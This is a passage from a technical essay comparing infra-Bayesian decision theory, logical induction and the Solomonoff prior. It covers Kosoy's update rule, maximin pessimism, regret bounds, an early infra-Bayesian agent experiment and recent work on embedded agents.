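Two infra-Bayesians who began with the same credal set and saw the same evidence can now prefer different bets because of what a yellow ball would have paid, even though both know the ball isn't yellow and so seem to have no reason to care. A logical inductor's prices don't depend on what anyone wants in this way.

Kosoy answers that one could challenge Bayes' rule on similar grounds, since priors are subjective and it isn't obvious why today's beliefs should have to follow from yesterday's. Bayes' rule keeps a Bayesian's later choices consistent with the plan that looked best at the start, and the new rule does the same for an agent that plans for the worst case. This consistency matters for a theory of learning because learning guarantees describe how well an agent does as judged from its prior. Kosoy accepts that an agent sometimes has good reason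 to trust its later judgement over its earlier one, for instance after running a calculation.

The urn also shows that no rule could satisfy the critic by ignoring the branches that didn't happen and also keep a maximin agent's plans stable. The best plan is to choose black if yellow pays $1 and red if yellow pays nothing. A rule that ignores what yellow pays must recommend the same colour in both cases, so it reverses the plan in one of them.

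The critic is still right that an updated infradistribution is not purely a state of belief, since it combines evidence with what the agent stands to gain or lose. An agent could keep the two separate by choosing a complete policy at the start and never updating, and Kosoy notes that plain credal sets are enough for this. But it would then have to decide in advance what to do after every possible history. The update rule lets it decide as it goes, but adamShimi points out that it still has to work out how much utility it would have received in the branches it can no longer reach.

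### A prior over incomplete hypotheses

A Bayesian has a prior over distributions, and an infra-Bayesian has a prior over credal sets. If hypothesis i has weight w_i, the value of a policy is

w_1 × (its lower expectation under hypothesis 1) + w_2 × (its lower expectation under hypothesis 2) + …

So the agent averages across hypotheses and assumes the worst case only within each one. If every credal set has one member, the formula gives the ordinary Bayesian expected value. In the half-predictable case, one hypothesis might be that each even bit repeats the one before it, another that the odd bits are all 1, and a third that every bit is the opposite of the one before it. Some of these can be true together, whereas two different complete descriptions of the sequence can't both be right.

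Kosoy and Appel proved a counterpart of Bayes' theorem for such priors. After an observation, each hypothesis updates separately, and its weight changes in proportion to a generalised probability of what the agent saw. This number is the lower expectation when the agent receives 1 in the observed branch minus the lower expectation when it receives 0 there, with payoffs in the other branches unchanged. For a single distribution, it is the ordinary probability of the observation. In the urn example, the number for "not yellow" is 1 if yellow pays $1 and 1/3 if yellow pays nothing, so the weights also depend on payoffs in branches that weren't observed. If nothing the agent does in the observed branch can improve its worst case under some hypothesis, the number is 0 and that hypothesis's weight becomes zero.

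Solomonoff's theory also fixes the weights, at 2^(−K(ν)), whereas infra-Bayesian theory works with any prior over credal sets. Kosoy has sketched a counterpart called "infra-Solomonoff" induction. Because M is uncomputable, a simple universe could contain only a predictor that uses a version of M with limited computing power. People often justify Solomonoff induction by saying that the universe is simple. To justify the limited version, they would also have to assume that the universe is easy to compute, which Kosoy thinks is false. A limited infra-Bayesian version would need only the assumption that the universe has some properties that are simple and easy to compute.

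Kosoy suggests building such a prior by starting with a simplicity prior over complete descriptions and replacing each description with a credal set that contains it and that the agent can handle. The result would have a form of dominance. As long as payoffs are never negative, a policy's value under the whole prior is at least w_i times its value under hypothesis i. But Kosoy's sketch doesn't determine which credal set should replace each description, so it doesn't yet define a single object that could take the place of M.

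### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Worst cases can be very different from typical ones. A person might have a stroke in the next few seconds, but people don't usually choose a plan based on how well it would turn out if that happened.

Kosoy replies that an infra-Bayesian agent wouldn't either, because it has a prior over many hypotheses. Some put a low upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and the agent can learn that one of these is true and plan accordingly. It assumes the worst only about things it can't learn.

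Suppose an agent facing the half-predictable sequence gives 99% of its weight to the hypothesis that leaves the odd bits open and 1% to the hypothesis that they are all 1. It would refuse a single even-money bet on an odd bit. But if it can bet on up to n of them, it can bet $1 on a 1 each time and stop after its first loss. Under the first hypothesis, the worst outcome is to lose $1 on the first bet. Under the second, it wins all n bets. The plan is therefore worth 0.01 × n − 0.99 dollars, which is positive if n is at least 100. So with enough bets available, the agent finds it worthwhile to test whether the odd bits are all 1, even though it gives that hypothesis only 1% of its weight.

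Appel's example is an agent that gives 95% of its weight to an ordinary gambling game and 5% to "anything could happen", including a meteor strike. Under the second hypothesis, every choice has the same terrible worst case, so that hypothesis adds the same amount to the value of each choice, and the agent plays the game as usual. One critic objected that a meteor doesn't make all choices equal, since it would still be better to have said goodbye to one's family. Appel agreed that an agent with complete Knightian uncertainty about the meteor would spend its time on goodbyes. With only 5% of the weight on that hypothesis, it would make small concessions, such as calling its parents.

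These replies show that the pessimism depends on the prior. An agent whose prior includes informative hypotheses will use them if they hold. But suppose the odd bits are 1s somewhat more often than not, and the only hypothesis in the prior that fits the sequence leaves those bits open. The agent will eventually stop betting on them, while a Bayesian with a crude model of a biased coin might make money. The same caution keeps the agent from ever losing to an opponent like Omega, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how often such opponents turn up.

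Kosoy has the agent consider the worst case rather than the best because this provides a guarantee. If the true environment belongs to a credal set, a policy's average reward will be at least its lower expectation. Assuming the best case provides no such lower bound. Another well-known rule is to minimise the largest possible regret, which is how far a policy's reward falls short of what the best policy would have received. Kosoy says that this rule reduces to maximin if hypotheses can depend on the agent's goals.

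### What the theory borrows

Most of these ingredients are older than infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy and Pathak credit the philosopher Isaac Levi with the term "credal set" and the statistician Peter Walley with a general theory of imprecise probability built around such sets. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed in 1989 that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if applying maximin to a set of distributions. According to adamShimi, Kosoy and Appel heard of Walley's work only after finishing most of their own research.

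In 2020, Kosoy and Appel counted the update rule among their main innovations. Kosoy has since acknowledged that Gilboa and Schmeidler published an equivalent rule in 1993. Gilboa and Schmeidler expressed theirs in terms of preferences between actions, without scale factors or constants.

Kosoy does claim, in the AXRP interview and since, that the connection to reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards over a long series of choices, is new. Gilboa and Schmeidler's decision-maker acts on one set of distributions, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent has many candidate sets and must learn from experience which it can rely on. The theory therefore has to establish which collections of sets an agent can learn and how much it loses while learning. Kosoy and Appel also apply the theory to environments that contain predictors like Omega, including Newcomb's problem, in which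 a predictor decides whether to put money in a box based on what it expects the agent to choose.

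## What each theory guarantees, compared with the universal prior

M's total expected squared error is at most K(μ)(ln 2)/2 for every computable distribution μ. Logical inductors match M up to a constant factor and sometimes beat it, but only in the limit, and they have no comparable explicit bound. Infra-Bayesian learners have explicit bounds, but for much narrower classes of hypotheses.

### Logical inductors dominate M

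A logical inductor can predict ordinary data as well as theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues add a new symbol to the language for each bit of a sequence, b₁, b₂ and so on, which the axioms never mention. The probability of the string 101 is then the price of "b₁ and not b₂ and b₃". Let P∞ stand for the limits that the prices approach. Garrabrant and co-authors prove that there is a positive constant C such that, for every finite string x,

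P∞(x) > C · M(x).

So P∞ dominates M, and since M dominates every computable distribution, P∞ does too. It therefore inherits M's error bound, with a larger constant.

If the price of "the first n bits are all 1" sank towards 0 as n grew, a trader could exploit the market by buying ever cheaper shares in these claims, because the axioms don't determine the bits and every share might pay out. The trader that keeps the price of an unprovable general claim below $1 uses the same strategy with shares in the claim's negation. The limiting prices of the all-1s claims must therefore all stay above some fixed positive number. The same is true of any list of sentences that a program can generate, provided that the sentences are jointly consistent with the axioms. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property uniform non-dogmatism.

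*Logical Induction* also proves that M does not dominate P∞. For any constant c, P∞ gives some string more than c times the probability that M gives it.

Peano arithmetic leaves some sentences undecided, and a complete extension of it settles them all without contradiction. Once the sentences are numbered, each complete extension can be written as an infinite string, with a 1 for every true sentence and a 0 for every false one. No program can print any of these strings, but a program can list the conditions they must meet, such as a 1 for each axiom and opposite bits for a sentence and its negation. By uniform non-dogmatism, P∞ gives a positive probability to all the conditions holding at once, and so to the set of complete extensions as a whole.

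M gives this set probability zero. Suppose instead that it gave the set 10%. For some k, the k-bit beginnings of these strings would have a total probability of at most 12%. A program could run the rising approximation to M until it had found 8% on longer strings with those beginnings, then take a vote on any sentence by checking whether most of that 8% had a 1 or a 0 in the sentence's position. If the vote went against a theorem, at least 4% would be on strings that aren't complete extensions. At most 8% of the 12% would then be left for the complete extensions, which contradicts the assumed 10%. So the vote would always give an answer, accepting every theorem and rejecting every sentence that the axioms refute. A classic result in computability theory is that no program can do this.

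The argument relies on estimates of M that never fall. A logical inductor's prices can rise or fall as they converge to their limits, so the argument does not apply to P∞.

This also explains why one can't get a theory of logical uncertainty by conditioning Solomonoff's predictor M on one more axiom of arithmetic each day. M's probability for the first n axioms tends to 0 as n grows, so the conditional probabilities are ratios of two numbers that both tend to 0, and they may behave badly. Vanishing probabilities are harmless when the data are coin tosses, because a computable distribution generates the data and the error bound applies. There is no such bound here, because no computable distribution gives the complete extensions positive probability. Conditioning does work for logical inductors, however. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if one starts with a logical inductor for pure logic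 and conditions its prices on one more axiom each day, the result is a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic.

### What a guarantee in the limit leaves out

Like M, P∞ is not computable. The prices on any particular day are computable, but they don't dominate M, because no computable predictor can, by Putnam's argument. The theorem's practical value therefore depends on how quickly the prices approach their limits.

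No computable formula can bound how long a theorem's price takes to get close to $1. Suppose one gave, for any theorem and any margin, a day after which the theorem's price would stay within that margin of $1. A program could then test any sentence by running two searches in parallel, one for a proof and the other for a day on which the price was lower than the formula allows for a theorem. If the sentence is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its limiting price is below $1, so the second search succeeds. The program would therefore decide which sentences are theorems, which no program can do. This argument applies to every logical inductor.

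The criterion also puts no limit on how bad the prices can be on any given day. If two markets differ on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is, because a trader that exploits one can make the same trades in the other, and its winnings will differ by at most a fixed amount. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a market that sets every price to zero on day 23 and is still a logical inductor. A market whose prices are nonsense for the first billion days can be one too. M's early predictions can also be terrible if the universal machine is badly chosen, but its error bound accounts for this because K(μ) is larger for such a machine.

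Logical induction also has no rule for action. It doesn't select which questions to work on, so a user can't direct it to concentrate on Goldbach's conjecture. An agent could use the prices to estimate the results of its actions, but Garrabrant and colleagues leave open a problem with this approach. If a deterministic program considers what would happen if it took each of three possible actions, its code already determines which one it will take, so two of the three suppositions contradict a mathematical fact. The limiting price of a refutable claim is 0, and no theorem guarantees sensible probabilities conditional on such a claim. These probabilities may well be reasonable before the claim is refuted, but Garrabrant and colleagues have no proof of this.

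### Regret against the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism starts from action, and its guarantees concern reward. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, studies an agent that chooses one of several options, called arms, in each of N rounds. The true hypothesis assigns a credal set of outcome distributions to each arm. In every round, an adversary who knows the history picks a distribution from the chosen arm's set. If V is the highest lower expectation that any arm offers, then

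regret = N · V − the agent's expected total reward.

A class of hypotheses is learnable if a single policy makes regret grow more slowly than the number of rounds, N, under every hypothesis in the class, whatever the adversary does. In the long run, the agent then earns an average of at least V per round, the same guarantee it would have if it had known the true hypothesis from the start.

In one of Kosoy's examples, a city sets its traffic lights each day, and people in one neighbourhood drive to the beach or the cinema. The average total number of trips is constant but unknown, while the split between the two destinations can change unpredictably, even in response to the lights. The city can learn this average, but it has to plan for the worst split.

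Kosoy's theorem rests on four assumptions. Each credal set consists of all distributions whose average outcome meets certain conditions. Those conditions are linear equations, such as "beach trips plus cinema trips average 0.6". The reward is a convex function of the outcome and changes no faster than the outcome does. Finally, a finite number of parameters, which enter the equations linearly, describe the hypotheses. Kosoy's algorithm then has regret of at most about

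(R/S) · D² · W^(5/6) · √N,

ignoring logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't grow with N. D is the number of parameters and W the number of independent equations. R measures the size of the parameters, and S measures the angle at which the solutions of the equations meet the edge of the outcome space. The bound is useless if they only graze it, because S is then close to 0. Since the total grows like √N, the average shortfall per round halves each time the number of rounds quadruples.

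The algorithm is pessimistic within each hypothesis but optimistic about which one is true. It keeps a list of hypotheses that fit the data, picks the one with the highest worst-case reward, and plays that hypothesis's best arm many times. Then it averages the outcomes and discards the hypotheses that don't fit the average. If the chosen hypothesis is true, the agent gets at least the worst-case reward on average. If the rewards fall short, the outcomes show that something is wrong with the hypothesis.

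The restriction to equations matters because many natural hypotheses are inequalities, such as "this route takes at most 20 minutes on average". Kosoy constructs a family of hypotheses that comes arbitrarily close to inequalities on D-dimensional outcomes and shows that regret must grow roughly as fast as N^((D−3)/(D−1)). With 21 dimensions, that is N^0.9, so the agent would need about a thousand times as many rounds to halve its average regret.

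Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extend the theory to general classes of hypotheses. They define a quantity that determines whether a class is learnable with regret that grows like some power of N below 1. They also treat episodes in which the agent moves between a finite number of states. Their regret after T episodes is at most about

H · √(S³AT),

where H is the length of an episode and S and A are now the numbers of states and actions. The best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3). After a million episodes, and leaving the other factors aside, that is the difference between 10,000 and 1,000.

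Appel and Kosoy give two reasons for using the worst case as the target, even though it may seem too easy. First, the usual target, the best choice in hindsight, is sometimes out of reach. In one family of these problems, regret measured against it must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Second, several hypotheses can be true at once, and an agent with low regret does about as well as the most favourable of them guarantees. In the half-predictable sequence, if the odd bits are all 1 and the class includes that hypothesis, the agent will eventually benefit from it.

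Their algorithm is not computationally efficient. Kosoy and Pathak have since found a learner that runs in polynomial time and has regret of about √T over T rounds, which is the best possible rate. It works when arms and outcomes are points in a ball, rewards are linear, and the hypotheses are linear equations that are not close to tangency. A simpler version of their algorithm keeps a region of average outcomes that it treats as possible and enlarges it whenever the adversary produces something outside it. This version doesn't need to learn about options that the adversary has but never uses, and it never does. Kosoy and Pathak also show that several small generalisations of this setting are NP-hard, so efficient learners for them are very unlikely to exist.

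These results are much stronger than anything known about AIXI without realizability. But the classes with explicit √N bounds have a fixed number of parameters or states, whereas M covers every computable hypothesis.

### The first working agent

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent and tested it on a choice between two arms. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the better arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent didn't assign a probability to the world being risky, while each Bayesian agent started with a prior probability for it.

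When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 9.6, the same as a Bayesian agent whose prior correctly gave them 99% probability. A greedy Bayesian agent, which always takes the arm with the highest expected reward, had a median regret of 609.6 when its prior gave risky worlds only 1% probability. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

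The figures fit a 1% chance of disaster per pull and runs of 100 rounds. With those values, each pull of the trapped arm adds 9.6 to regret on average, which implies that the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled it once and the misinformed Bayesian more than 60 times. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4, which implies that the infra-Bayesian agent typically chose it in 99 rounds out of 100. Its regret there grows linearly with the number of rounds, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge.

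This doesn't contradict the √N bounds, because Aryal and co-authors compare the agent with a policy that knows the true world. If the hypothesis leaves open whether the world is risky, no policy can guarantee more than the 0.3 per round from the arm without the trap. The agent gets that almost from the start, so it has hardly any regret in Kosoy's sense. Which measure is more relevant depends on whether the agent could have learned that the world was safe.

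The comparison in risky worlds also depends heavily on the Bayesian's prior. With the same figures, a Bayesian who knows which arm gives a reward more often will avoid that arm if the probability of a risky world is above 4%, since 0.7 − 10 × 0.04 = 0.3. The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage is therefore over Bayesians who are wrongly confident that the world is safe. Aryal and colleagues note that in another experiment, a Bayesian with a uniform prior would have chosen the same arm as their agent.

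They also tested Newcomb's problem, with $1 in a transparent box and $10 in an opaque box if the predictor expects the agent to leave the transparent one. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the opaque box is worth 10α on average and taking both is worth 10(1 − α) + 1. These are equal at α = 0.55, and the agent took one box above that accuracy and both below it. The test shows that an agent that evaluates whole policies can handle an environment that responds to its policy. But the agent knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the test doesn't show that it could discover such an environment for itself.

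All these problems have a finite number of outcomes, no changing state and few hypotheses. The experiments confirm that the update rule can be implemented and that it reduces to Bayes' rule when it should, but they provide little evidence about larger problems.

### Does each theory cover the other's gap?

Logical induction weakens the assumption of realizability as well as that of logical omniscience, because a trader needs to find only part of a pattern. In the half-predictable sequence, one trader can bet that each even-numbered bit will match the bit before it and ignore the odd-numbered bits. The market learns the pattern without any trader having a hypothesis about the whole sequence. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest applying their method to the bits of a webcam image, possibly alongside mathematical sentences, so that one market would learn about both. They left the details to later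 work.

Kosoy turned the idea into a theorem in 2017, in *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models*. An incomplete model is a convex set of distributions, much like a credal set. Given a countable list of these models, Kosoy's method produces forecasts that converge to any model on the list that the true distribution satisfies. Appel and Kosoy's newer algorithm also draws on markets, imitating a prediction market to estimate the true hypothesis.

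Such a forecaster still has to give a probability for every odd bit, so an agent that bets on its forecasts can lose money as Bob did to Omega. Markets can learn partial patterns, but unlike maximin, they don't give an agent a rule for when to decline a bet.

A credal set can represent uncertainty about a digit of pi as easily as about a coin toss, but the regret bounds don't show how an agent could learn about digits it hasn't computed. Kosoy proposed infra-Bayesian physicalism for this in 2021. Its hypotheses describe the physical world and the outputs of programs together, and the agent can be uncertain about both. One can work out from such a hypothesis which programs the world is running, and the agent's goals concern those programs and their outputs. An embedded agent can therefore represent itself as one of the programs. Kosoy proved several properties of these definitions, but none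 is a counterpart to provability induction, the theorem that a logical inductor learns to trust provable claims before it sees the proofs. An agent with the guarantees of both theories has so far only been proposed.

### Repairing Solomonoff's framework instead

Other researchers have kept the universal prior and tried to fit the agent into it. Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examine how AIXI fails as an embedded agent. They focus on a variant that applies M to the whole record of actions and observations, so the agent also predicts its own actions. If those actions are uncomputable, as AIXI's generally are, no hypothesis in M's class describes the whole record.

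This resembles the half-predictable sequence, with actions in place of the odd bits and observations in place of the even ones. If the environment is computable and deterministic, the theorem by Lattimore and colleagues implies that the normalised predictor learns to predict the observations, whereas the unnormalised M may not. But the theorem covers only observations that follow the actions the agent takes, and to choose well the agent also has to predict what would follow the actions it rejects.

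*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, published by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues in November 2025, describes agents that start from a Solomonoff prior and predict their own actions along with their observations, so they are uncertain about themselves as well as the rest of the world. Such an agent can reason that others running similar algorithms will probably act as it does, which allows forms of cooperation unavailable to agents that treat themselves as separate from the world. The paper shows that idealised versions of these agents can predict one another consistently. This addresses realizability in games between similar agents, but the agents still need unlimited computing power.
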